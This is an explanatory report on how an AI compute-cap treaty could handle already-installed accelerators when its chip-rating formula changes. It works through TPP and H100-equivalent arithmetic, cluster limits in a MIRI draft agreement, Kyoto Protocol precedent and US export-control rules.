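# Installed AI chips when a compute treaty revises its metric

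## Compute caps, chip ratings and installed stock

A compute cap is a limit, agreed between states, on how much computing power each may hold for artificial intelligence. In practice it limits each state's stock of accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built to do the vast numbers of multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend line. Accelerators differ so much in speed that a country with a hundred thousand fast chips can have more computing power than one with half a million slow ones. A cap therefore needs a common unit, and each chip model needs a rating, which is the number of those units that one chip of that model counts for.

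Chip ratings come from a formula that is unlikely to last, because chip designs and uses keep changing. By the time the parties revise it, they will own chips, possibly millions, that they bought and declared under the old version. The treaty needs a rule for these chips, which are called the installed stock. No such treaty is known to be in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the international proposals for controlling AI computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation.

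### From a chip's speed to its rating

US export rules rate chips in Total Processing Performance (TPP). A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, uses the same measure:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies, so a chip working in the FP16 format has a bit length of 16. The speed has to be the "non-sparse" one. Manufacturers sometimes also quote a higher speed, which holds only when many of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

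The H100 performs about 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

The formula includes bit length because a bare count of operations is ambiguous. Ansari describes a US executive order of October 2023 (revoked in January 2025) that placed reporting duties on cloud providers whose clusters exceeded 10^20 operations per second. That threshold is about 101,000 H100s counted in FP16 but only about 50,000 counted in 8-bit operations, which the H100 performs roughly twice as fast. Multiplying by bit length removes the discrepancy, since twice the speed at half the length gives the same TPP.

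National totals in TPP are unwieldy because each chip has thousands, and much of the literature instead uses H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of H100s. A chip's H100-equivalent is its TPP divided by the H100's, so a chip with a TPP of 7,912 is half an H100-equivalent. The draft on If Anyone Builds It rounds the H100's speed up to 990 trillion operations, which gives a TPP of 15,840. The difference is only 0.1 per cent, but across a million H100s it equals the computing power of about a thousand more, so a treaty would have to specify which figure it uses.

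### The arithmetic of a cap

Suppose a party holds n₁ chips of one model, n₂ of another, and so on, and that the models have ratings r₁, r₂ and so on. The party's total is

T = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … = Σ nᵢrᵢ

and the party complies as long as T ≤ C, where C is the cap. The difference C − T is its headroom, the amount it may still add.

In a hypothetical case, a party holds 100,000 H100s, each rated 1, and 200,000 chips of a slower model B, each rated 0.5. Its total is 100,000 + 100,000 = 200,000 H100-equivalents. Under a cap of 220,000, it could add 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 40,000 more model B chips.

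Four events can change that headroom even if the party neither buys nor scraps a chip. They are easy to confuse because each appears as a new number in the same register.

| Event | What changes in the example | Total | Cap | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New formula | The parties add a term for memory; model B, which has plenty, goes from 0.5 to 0.65 | 230,000 | 220,000 | −10,000 |
| New rating for one model | A software update makes model B a tenth faster; the formula stays as it was and B goes to 0.55 | 210,000 | 220,000 | 10,000 |
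| New cap | The parties agree to hold less | 200,000 | 190,000 | −10,000 |
| Correction of an error | The party had entered 20,000 of its model B chips twice | 190,000 | 220,000 | 30,000 |

The new formula and the new cap both leave the party 10,000 units over. The parties adopted the new cap to reduce everyone's computing power, but they may not have intended the new formula to put anyone over the limit. A party put over by the formula can fairly complain that it did nothing and that its machines are no more powerful than they were the day before. It also matters to the other side whether a revision was a better measurement or a tighter limit presented as one.

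A correction, unlike the other three, also applies to the past. If the register listed 20,000 chips too many, the party's declarations since the mistake were wrong as well. A new rating for one model leaves earlier declarations valid, because the chip was slower before the update. This distinction could be hard to apply in a dispute. A party that finds a rating inconvenient has reason to call it an error, and one that has understated a chip's speed will prefer to call the change an update.

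If the treaty counts in H100-equivalents, an H100 counts as 1 under any formula, so a revision changes only the ratings of other models. The total for a country with mostly H100s would barely change, while the total for one that relies on Ascend chips could rise or fall by a wide margin.

### Why the formula would change

Developers increasingly train and run models on numbers of 8 bits or fewer. Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies speed by bit length, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the bit length scores the same, though it may do twice the useful work if the model tolerates the lower precision. For training runs, the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site counts FP16-equivalent operations or raw operations in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher, but it rates chips by plain TPP. An H100 that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit work can therefore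 use up a training allowance twice as fast while its rating stays the same.

TPP also has no term for memory, although a chip running a large trained model often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Two chips with equal TPP can therefore differ a good deal in how many users they serve. The formula leaves out the bandwidth between chips too, which matters when thousands of them work on one training run. Rule-writers have so far handled that bandwidth separately from the chip's rating. The 2023 executive order, as Ansari describes it, paired its speed threshold with networking of 100 gigabits per second.

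Better algorithms are a reason to lower the cap and leave the formula alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. A fixed quantity of computing power therefore becomes more dangerous with time, but an H100 still does the same number of operations, so its rating should not change. There can also be reasons to raise a limit without changing its unit. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities, and Ansari reports a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10^26 because ordinary frontier training has grown so fast.

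### Where things stand

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their draft shows how far the field has got in setting numbers for chips. It describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory onwards, and move them into facilities that inspectors can watch. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, a quantity that cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better AI methods and puts an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, in charge of the whole arrangement.

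The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to a cluster, so the same sum is taken over the chips in a building or network rather than a country. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one place total exactly 16 and stay within the limit. The version on If Anyone Builds It lists three such servers as an example of a cluster that exceeds it. The threshold fits the training limits fairly well, since sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

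This scheme does not limit how many chips a country may own, provided they are in monitored facilities. A revised rating would therefore not put the United States or China over a national limit, but it could still make a legal room of servers illegal. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study. They expect the thresholds to change, possibly after the agreement takes effect, and the draft includes a procedure for that.

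Governments have agreed to much less than the drafts propose. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording. The two texts nearly match, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither limits chips or computing power. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought these modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

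The next round, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, did not go much further. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The one specific result was an agreement between the two leaders to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described to CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

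Chips came up that month as a grievance. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For a national cap to be adopted, the parties would first have to want a treaty and then choose a cap as its form.

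Researchers have written little about what a compute treaty that revises its metric should do with chips it has already counted. The best evidence of this gap is *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which sorts the policies in eight proposed AI agreements into 34 categories. None of the categories deals with re-rating a chip after it has been counted. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations. Two include caps on chip production, which limit new chips but not the existing stock. The survey covers only verification and enforcement, so it could have missed a re-rating rule in a proposal's legal clauses.

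Discussions of existing chips in this literature focus on finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of them to enter a regime through declarations when a country joins. They draw on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and can trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Scher and colleagues insist on locating the old chips even though new production will soon outnumber them, because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Both papers allow for the threshold to change over time, but neither considers the case where the threshold stays the same and the chips' ratings change, which is odd given the size of the existing stock.

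Four possible responses follow from the notation. A treaty can keep the old ratings for installed chips and apply new ones only to later purchases (grandfathering), but then two identical chips can count differently depending on when they arrived. It can apply the new ratings to everything (a retroactive recount), with or without a restated cap, which is the old cap converted into the new units so that the change of method does not by itself tighten or loosen the limit. It can move installed chips from old ratings to new ones over several years (a transition period). Or it can leave the ratings alone and let a party reduce n by altering chips, certifying that they no longer serve the controlled purpose, or both (reclassification). A treaty could combine several of these, for example by phasing in a recount over three years and then allowing reclassification for any party still over its cap.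 Bank capital regulators, greenhouse-gas accountants, arms control negotiators and the officials who write US chip export rules have all had to change a measure or counting rule when the things being measured were already in place.

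## How a new metric changes a country's total

The percentage change in a country's total after a revision depends on how much each chip model's rating changes and on that model's share of the total, regardless of the size of the country's stock.

Suppose a party holds nᵢ chips of model i, whose rating goes from rᵢ to rᵢ′. The party has the same chips on the day after the revision as on the day before, so its total goes from T = Σ nᵢrᵢ to T′ = Σ nᵢrᵢ′. The new rating is the old one times the ratio rᵢ′ ÷ rᵢ, so model i adds nᵢrᵢ × (rᵢ′ ÷ rᵢ) to the new total. Now divide by T. The quantity nᵢrᵢ ÷ T is the model's share of the old total, or sᵢ, which gives

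T′ ÷ T = Σ sᵢ × (rᵢ′ ÷ rᵢ)

The total therefore changes by the average of the rating changes, weighted by each model's share of the old total. In the earlier example, half of the party's 200,000 units came from H100s and half from model B. The H100's rating stayed the same and model B's rose from 0.5 to 0.65, a factor of 1.3, so the total rose by a factor of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.15, to 230,000.

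The percentage change in a country's total is a weighted average of the percentage changes in its chips' ratings. So if a proposed formula raises no chip's rating by more than 30 per cent, no country's total can rise by more than 30 per cent, whatever chips it owns. Negotiators can work out this limit before any country declares its chips.

The weights are shares of units, which can differ greatly from shares of chips. A party with 900,000 old chips rated 0.1 and 100,000 new chips rated 2.5 has 340,000 units. The old chips are 90 per cent of its inventory but supply only 90,000 of those units, or about 26 per cent. If a revision doubled only their rating, the party's total would rise by about 26 per cent.

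The formula does not work for a chip that the old metric left out, because its old rating is zero and the ratio is undefined. The parties have to add nᵢrᵢ′ ÷ T for that chip separately. A revision might bring in chips that nobody had counted before, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines AI chips broadly enough to include hardware designed for other purposes if someone could repurpose it for AI.

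A revision is neutral between the parties when it multiplies every party's total by the same number. The parties can then multiply the caps by that number too, so each uses the same fraction of its cap as before. A revision is always neutral if every chip's rating changes by the same factor, whatever chips the parties hold, or if the parties all hold the same mix of chips. For example, if two countries each get half their total from a chip whose rating stays the same and half from one whose rating rises by a third, both totals rise by a sixth. If neither condition holds, two totals can change by the same factor only by coincidence.

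Neither condition is likely to hold. Changing every chip's rating by the same proportion would only change the unit, like switching from pounds to kilograms. A treaty that counts in H100-equivalents cannot make such a change, because the H100's rating is fixed at 1 and every other rating would therefore have to stay the same. The United States and China also hold different mixes of chips, partly because of American policy. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how US export controls have for years forced Chinese laboratories to train their models on less capable hardware.

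### A revised cluster limit

The draft by Scher and colleagues has already gone through a small revision of this kind. Its first version, from November 2025, requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, measured by TPP alone. It rounds the H100's TPP to 15,840, so the limit is 253,440. A later version uses the more exact 15,824, which lowers the limit to 253,184, and adds a limit of 1,280 GB on accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. This is the amount that 16 H100s have at 80 GB each.

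Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training, in which someone spreads a large training run over many clusters that are each too small to require monitoring. Each of these clusters normally has to store all or a large part of the model, so limiting a cluster's memory also limits the model's size. A TPP limit restricts model size badly, because some chips have low TPP but a lot of memory.

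Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for sale in China under US export limits, is the clearest case. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists it at 148 trillion FP16 operations per second with 96 GB of memory. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's. Under the first version of the draft, a room could hold 107 H20s without being monitored. Together they would have more than 10,000 GB of memory, eight times as much as 16 H100s. The later version lowers the limit to 13 H20s, with 1,248 GB in total.

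| Chip | Smallest monitored cluster, first version | Smallest monitored cluster, later version |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | 17 chips | 17 chips |
| H200 (141 GB) | 17 chips | 10 chips |
| H20 (96 GB) | 108 chips | 14 chips |

The H200 is a later version of the H100 with the same processing speed and more memory. An owner with two eight-chip H200 servers in one building was under the first limit but would be well over the later one. The change would not affect an owner of two H100 servers.

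On TPP alone, correcting the H100's figure would have lowered the H20 threshold by one chip, because 107 H20s have a combined TPP of 253,376, which is between the original and corrected limits.

In this revision the drafters kept the existing ratings and added a memory limit alongside the TPP limit. For a cluster made up of a single chip model, this has the same effect as giving the chip the higher of two ratings, one for TPP and one for memory. The H20's effective rating rises eightfold, from 0.15 to 1.2. For any chip with at least as much memory per unit of speed as the H100, the memory limit binds before the TPP limit or at the same point, so the TPP limit no longer makes a difference for the three chips in the table. This seems slightly inconsistent with the drafters' stated view, kept in the later version, that memory and other properties matter less overall than operations per second.

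A national treaty could copy the method and give each country a cap in gigabytes as well as one in TPP. The US export rule of January 2026 has a similar structure. According to CNAS, it allows sales to China of chips that fall below thresholds for both memory and processing. Separate caps would avoid re-rating any chip for its memory, but the parties would have to agree on another number. A country whose chips have a lot of memory for their speed would also reach the new cap long before the old one. It would have the same complaint as a country that a new formula had put over its limit.

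### How far chip rankings diverge

A single rating works well if chips that do more operations per second also have more memory and faster access to it. Chips don't always follow this pattern, and export controls have made the mismatch worse, because a manufacturer that has to keep one specification under a legal limit will try to compensate by improving others. The table compares three Nvidia chips on three measures, with the H100 set to 1 on each.

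| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Rating by TPP | Rating by memory | Rating by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | about 3.4 TB/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. The H100's figure is derived from Nvidia's statement that the H200 has 1.4 times the H100's bandwidth. The H100 and H200 tie for first by TPP, with the H20 far behind, but the H100 ranks last on the other two measures.

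Which ranking is right depends on the job. TPP measures raw arithmetic, and a chip with little of it will be slow at training a model however much memory it has. TPP is a weaker guide to inference, which means running a finished model for users. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) found that one of the three chips Nvidia was preparing for China (the H20, the L20 and the L2) was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running large language models. This was presumably the H20, which has the most memory of the three. They were writing before the chips went into mass production, so the figure deserves some caution. A general benchmark result that Wccftech reported later put the H20 28 per cent below the top H100. An H20 is therefore worth 0.15 of an H100 by TPP, about 0.7 by the general benchmark and more than 1.2 by the inference figure.

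The H200 gives a cleaner comparison, since it differs from the H100 mainly in its memory. Nvidia advertises it as 1.9 times faster than the H100 at running Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and 1.6 times faster at running a model the size of GPT-3. These are Nvidia's own preliminary figures and probably overstate the gains. Still, the H200's TPP is no higher than the H100's.

The H100's memory size varies by version. Nvidia sells one version, the H100 NVL, as a linked pair of cards with 94 GB each. Scher and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by naming the SXM version, which plugs into a server board, as their reference chip. If the metric included memory, a treaty that defined its basic unit only as an "H100" could be wrong about that unit's memory by up to 17 per cent.

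Huawei's position also depends heavily on the metric. CNAS uses TPP to convert two forecasts of the company's 2026 output into H200-equivalents. One forecast is 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, and the other is 600,000 of these plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS assumes that a 910D roughly matches an H100 and averages the two forecasts to get 390,000 H200-equivalents, which implies that a 910C counts for about 0.76 of an H200. A memory-only metric would raise the 910C's rating if the chip had more than about 61 GB. Published descriptions usually list 128 GB, which would give it a rating of 1.6, about twice its rating by TPP.

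In the same appendix, CNAS converts AMD's MI325X chips into H200-equivalents by 8-bit operations per second, and Huawei's chips by TPP. The two methods give different results for any chip that does not run exactly twice as fast in 8-bit work as in 16-bit work. Mixing them does little harm in a rough estimate, but in a treaty it would cause disputes.

Other comparisons show a similar lack of order. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, ranks four AI chips from least to most computing power. They have 4, 8, 6 and 8 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, respectively, so the second chip has more stacks than the more powerful third chip.

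A new formula would probably combine speed and memory, and how it combined them would matter as much as the weight it gave to each. Suppose the parties give memory a weight of one quarter. If they add the two weighted ratings, the H20 scores 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.41. If they multiply the ratings, with the weights as exponents, it scores 0.15^0.75 × 1.2^0.25 = 0.25. The H200's score changes little, from 1.19 when added to 1.15 when multiplied. A country with 100,000 H20s would have 15,000 units under TPP, 25,000 under the multiplied formula and 41,000 under the added one.

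### The size of the installed stocks

The best public estimates of who owns these chips come from Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The 2025 share would be about 14 million H100-equivalents. This figure counts chips by owner, and some of them are outside the United States, so a treaty that assigned chips to the country where they are located would get a different figure.

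China's total is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* records the group's April 2026 estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power, which puts the country's whole stock at about 2 million, or a tenth of the world's. An older Epoch estimate, which CNAS uses, gives the United States 74.4 per cent of the world's computing power in early 2025 and countries other than the United States and China 11.5 per cent, leaving 14 per cent for China.

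At this scale, a modest change in one chip's rating can affect a country's total more than a whole programme of purchases. Google's own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) account for almost 4 million of its H100-equivalents. If a revision lowered the rating of every TPU by a tenth, the American total would fall by about 400,000 H100-equivalents, which is a fifth of what China probably owns and slightly more than CNAS's estimate of China's domestic production for 2026. American negotiators would have to study a new formula's effect on TPUs as closely as Chinese negotiators would study its effect on Ascend chips.

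Uncertainty about how many chips China has is greater than the likely effect of a revision. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about two thirds of China's estimated total. The mix of chips is uncertain too. CNAS calculated in January 2026 that the new US export rule would let China buy up to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, enough to raise its stock by almost half, but Chinese customs authorities were reportedly telling agents at the time that H200s could not enter the country. If the imports went ahead, China's stock would look more like the American one, and a revision would affect the two countries more evenly. If they did not, Huawei's chips would make up a growing share of China's total, and the way the metric rates them would affect that total more.

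The mix of American chips has also changed fast. CNAS estimates that US computing power has historically grown about threefold a year, and at that rate chips less than a year old always supply two thirds of the total. A cap would slow this turnover, because a country at its limit can install a new chip only if it retires an old one. Chips that a country owned on the day of a revision could then supply much of its total for years.

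### Parties A and B

An invented example makes the rules for installed chips easier to compare. Two countries, A and B, each have a cap of 1,000,000 units. Country A owns fewer, faster chips than B. It has 500,000 of model X, the treaty's reference chip, rated 1.0, and 180,000 of model Y, rated 2.5. Country B has 1,000,000 of model Z and 600,000 of model W, which are slower but have plenty of memory. The parties then adopt a formula that gives memory more weight.

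| Party and chip | Number | Old rating | Old units | New rating | New units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model X | 500,000 | 1.0 | 500,000 | 1.0 | 500,000 |
| A: model Y | 180,000 | 2.5 | 450,000 | 2.4 | 432,000 |
| **A: total** | 680,000 | | **950,000** | | **932,000** |
| B: model Z | 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 600,000 | 0.8 | 800,000 |
| B: model W | 600,000 | 0.5 | 300,000 | 0.6 | 360,000 |
| **B: total** | 1,600,000 | | **900,000** | | **1,160,000** |

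The share-weighted formula gives the same totals. Party A drew 52.6 per cent of its old total from X, whose rating did not change, and 47.4 per cent from Y, whose rating fell by 4 per cent. Its new total is therefore 0.526 × 1 + 0.474 × 0.96 = 0.981 times its old total. Party B drew two thirds of its old total from Z, whose rating rose by a third, and one third from W, whose rating rose by a fifth. Its new total is 1.289 times the old one.

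Before the revision, B had 100,000 units of headroom. Afterwards it is 160,000 units over its cap, the equivalent of 200,000 Z chips, although it has not bought or switched on anything. A different mix of Z and W would not have kept B under the cap, because the smallest possible increase for a party with only those two models is 20 per cent, which would have taken B to 1,080,000. Party A gains 18,000 units of headroom, enough for 7,500 more Y chips. On the treaty's measure, B used to have 5 per cent less computing power than A and now has 24 per cent more.

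B can object, as any party could, that the new formula puts it over its cap. A can answer that B's machines always did more than the old metric showed, at least when running models for users. If the new formula is a better measure, A has a point about B's computing power, but that does not settle whether B should have to give up chips that were legal when it bought them.

B exceeds the unchanged cap partly because the treaty uses X as its reference chip. One X was worth 1.67 Zs under the old formula and is worth 1.25 under the new one. Suppose the treaty had counted in Z-equivalents from the start, with the caps converted at the old rate to 1,000,000 ÷ 0.6, or about 1,667,000. Under the new formula, Party A's total would fall from about 1,583,000 to 1,165,000 and B's from 1,500,000 to 1,450,000, leaving both well within the cap. B would still have 24 per cent more than A, as it does when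 the unit is X, because the new formula sets only the chips' values relative to one another.

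## Keeping old ratings for installed chips

When a revision takes effect under grandfathering, party B's Z and W chips keep their old ratings. Its total stays at 900,000 units under a cap of 1,000,000, so it does not have to scrap or alter anything. It also keeps its 100,000 units of headroom, but a new Z chip now counts for 0.8 units instead of 0.6, so B can add only 125,000 of them instead of 166,667. If the new formula is a fair measure, B's installed chips amount to 1,160,000 units, 260,000 more than the register shows.

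Party A has less reason to like the rule, because a recount would lower its total from 950,000 to 932,000. The parties could address this by letting each owner choose between the old and new ratings. Owners would then choose the lower rating for every model, and the combined register would total less than under either formula.

### What the old rating attaches to

Chips break, wear out and change hands, and what happens to the old rating then depends on what the parties attached it to.

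The narrowest option is to attach the old rating to individual chips. The register lists serial numbers on the revision date, and each listed chip keeps its old rating for as long as it is in service. Repair is simple when a fan or power supply fails, but harder when the accelerator itself fails. Data-centre accelerators usually come as a module containing the processor and its memory, and engineers replace the whole module. The replacement has a new serial number and enters at the new rating, so each failed Z that B replaces adds 0.2 units to its total. Moving a chip between B's own sites does not affect its rating, provided inspectors can match the serial number at the new address. Resale within B does not change the national total, but a sale abroad does. If the chip keeps its old rating after export, a used Z is worth more than an identical new one to any buyer near its cap, since 60,000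 units of headroom can hold 100,000 old Zs but only 75,000 new ones. If the chip loses its old rating on export, the sale removes 0.6 units from the seller's total and adds 0.8 to the buyer's.

Attaching the rating to a listed model is much simpler. The treaty contains a table of old ratings, and every Z counts for 0.6 regardless of when its owner bought it, so nobody has to know how old a chip is or where it has been. But newly made Zs get the old rating too. B could again buy 166,667 Zs with its headroom, and its chipmaker would have a good reason to keep making the Z for years, or to give it better memory without changing the name.

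The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the chip export rules, has had to guard against both problems. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out. Exporters must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. A treaty with a list of legacy models would need similar rules, probably including a production cut-off date.

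A third possibility is a fixed legacy total. The parties work out B's stock in both units on the revision date, find a difference of 260,000, and give B a permanent credit of that size. They then count everything B owns at the new ratings and subtract the credit, which gives 900,000. B can repair, replace and move its chips as it likes, because swapping one Z for another leaves the total unchanged. If it sells 1,000 Zs abroad, its total falls by 800 and the buyer's rises by 800. But B would keep the credit even after scrapping its last Z. In effect, B's cap would be 1,260,000 new units, while A, whose credit would be minus 18,000, would have a cap of 982,000. A seems unlikely to accept that for long.

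Finally, the parties can delay the new formula until the current treaty period ends. Until then, the old formula applies to every chip, including those bought after the revision, so no one has to distinguish them from chips bought earlier.

| Old rating attaches to | Repair or replacement | Sale abroad | Move between sites | New Z chips B can add at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual chip | Lost if the accelerator itself is new | Depends on whether the rating travels | Kept, if inspectors can trace the chip | 125,000 |
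| Listed model | Kept | Kept | Kept | 166,667 |
| Fixed legacy total | No effect on the credit | Credit stays with the seller | No effect | 125,000 |
| Current treaty period | Kept until the period ends | Kept until the period ends | Kept until the period ends | 166,667 |

### The Kyoto clauses

Waiting until the period ends to apply a revised metric has the clearest treaty precedent, Article 5 of the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). The protocol limits industrialised countries' emissions of several greenhouse gases, so it needs an exchange rate between them, as a compute treaty needs one between chips. It uses global warming potentials, which convert a tonne of each gas into an equivalent number of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

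Article 5(3) of the Kyoto Protocol adopts the global warming potentials that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had accepted and the parties had agreed on in 1997. It requires the parties to review these potentials regularly and revise them where appropriate, but any revision applies only to limits for a "commitment period adopted subsequent to that revision", not to limits already agreed. Article 5(2) puts the same restriction on revisions to the methods countries use to estimate their emissions.

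A hypothetical country shows why this protects a party that planned under the old rule. In 1990 it emits 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane. The protocol used a global warming potential of 21 for methane, so the country's total is 111 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Article 3(7) sets the allowance for 2008 to 2012 as a percentage of the 1990 figure, multiplied by five. At 92 per cent, the country may emit 510.6 million tonnes over the period. It cuts its carbon dioxide to 81 million tonnes a year, keeps its methane at the 1990 level, and expects to emit 510 million tonnes in total.

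In 2007, a year before the period began, the IPCC raised methane's global warming potential to 25. If the new figure had applied at once, the country's total would have been 530 million tonnes, 19.4 million over its allowance, even though it had emitted exactly what it planned. Closing power stations and mending gas pipes takes years, so the country could hardly have made up the difference in time. Article 5(3) kept the old figure in force until the end of 2012, and the parties used 25 for the period that started in 2013.

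Under this wording, the cut-off is the date on which the parties adopt a period's limits, which can be well before the period starts. Article 3(9) of the UNFCCC text told the parties to begin considering the next set of limits at least seven years before the first period ended. If they had settled the limits for 2013 onwards in 2008 and revised the potentials in 2010, the new potentials would not have applied until the period after that. A party negotiating a limit therefore always knows the formula the others will use to judge its compliance.

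Kyoto is a better model for when to revise a metric than for how to treat installed chips. Emissions are counted in the year they occur, and each country's account starts again from zero when a new period opens, but chips carry over. B would enter the next period with the same 1,600,000 chips, now counted as 1,160,000 units, so the clause would give it a few years' notice and a part in negotiating the next cap, but not a right to keep the chips.

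Kyoto does let countries carry over unused allowance. Article 3(13) adds it to their allowance for later periods, with no conversion for a change in warming potentials. Twenty-five tonnes saved under the old figures would have covered about 1.2 tonnes of methane, but would cover only one tonne under the new figures. A compute treaty that let parties bank unused headroom would have the same small gap.

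The main drawback of waiting is that the parties keep using a formula they know to be wrong. CNAS estimates that American computing power has grown threefold a year. If that rate held over a five-year period, a revision early in the period could leave most of the chips in the register with out-of-date ratings before the new formula took effect. One remedy would be to publish every party's total under both formulas during the wait but judge compliance only by the old one. B's neighbours would then at least see the figure of 1,160,000.

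### Chips already delivered under US export rules

US export controls are the only real case in which officials changed a chip metric while the chips were in use. They are an imperfect guide because they do not cap anyone's stock of chips, but BIS has had to decide what owners may do with chips that a new test brought under the controls after delivery.

The first version of the controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this test with a simpler one based on TPP and performance density. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explains that performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's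 logic in square millimetres. Slower links no longer kept a chip outside the controls, and from 17 November 2023 the H800 and other chips needed a licence for export to China.

Chinese companies already had H800s running, and none of the eleven changes that BIS lists in the rule's introduction mentions chips already delivered. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Keeping a chip in a data centre and running it is none of these, so the owners could go on using what they had lawfully bought without a clause giving the chips a special status.

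BIS had been more explicit about technical knowledge a year earlier. Its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022) says that a foreign person who lawfully received controlled technology before the rule took effect needs no new licence for it, but needs one for different technology. The reasoning is that people keep what they have learned. This argument is weaker for chips, because an owner can hand over a chip or switch it off.

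Owners could legally keep chips that fell under the new test in 2023, but the chips were hard to sell. A Chinese company that wants to sell its H800s to another Chinese company needs a licence, because the regulations treat a change of end user or end use inside a foreign country as an in-country transfer. An owner that moves the same servers to another of its buildings and uses them for the same purpose is not making such a transfer.

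In January 2026 BIS added a second measure, memory bandwidth. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200, still need a licence for China, but BIS now reviews applications to export them from the United States case by case instead of presuming denial. It still presumes denial for transfers within China, so a Chinese company that wants to sell an H200 there will probably be refused. The change therefore favours new shipments over installed chips, which is the reverse of grandfathering.

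The rules on servicing are the most useful part for a treaty drafter, because they define when a repaired machine is still the same machine. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, from a continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations that is not the official legal edition, lists the few exemptions from licensing that remain open for advanced AI chips bound for China, and repair is one of them. Its conditions are in eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*:

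- The exporter may send parts one for one, for immediate repair of equipment that reached its owner lawfully.
- The part may not improve the equipment's performance or capability.
- Somebody must destroy the old part or return it to the supplier.
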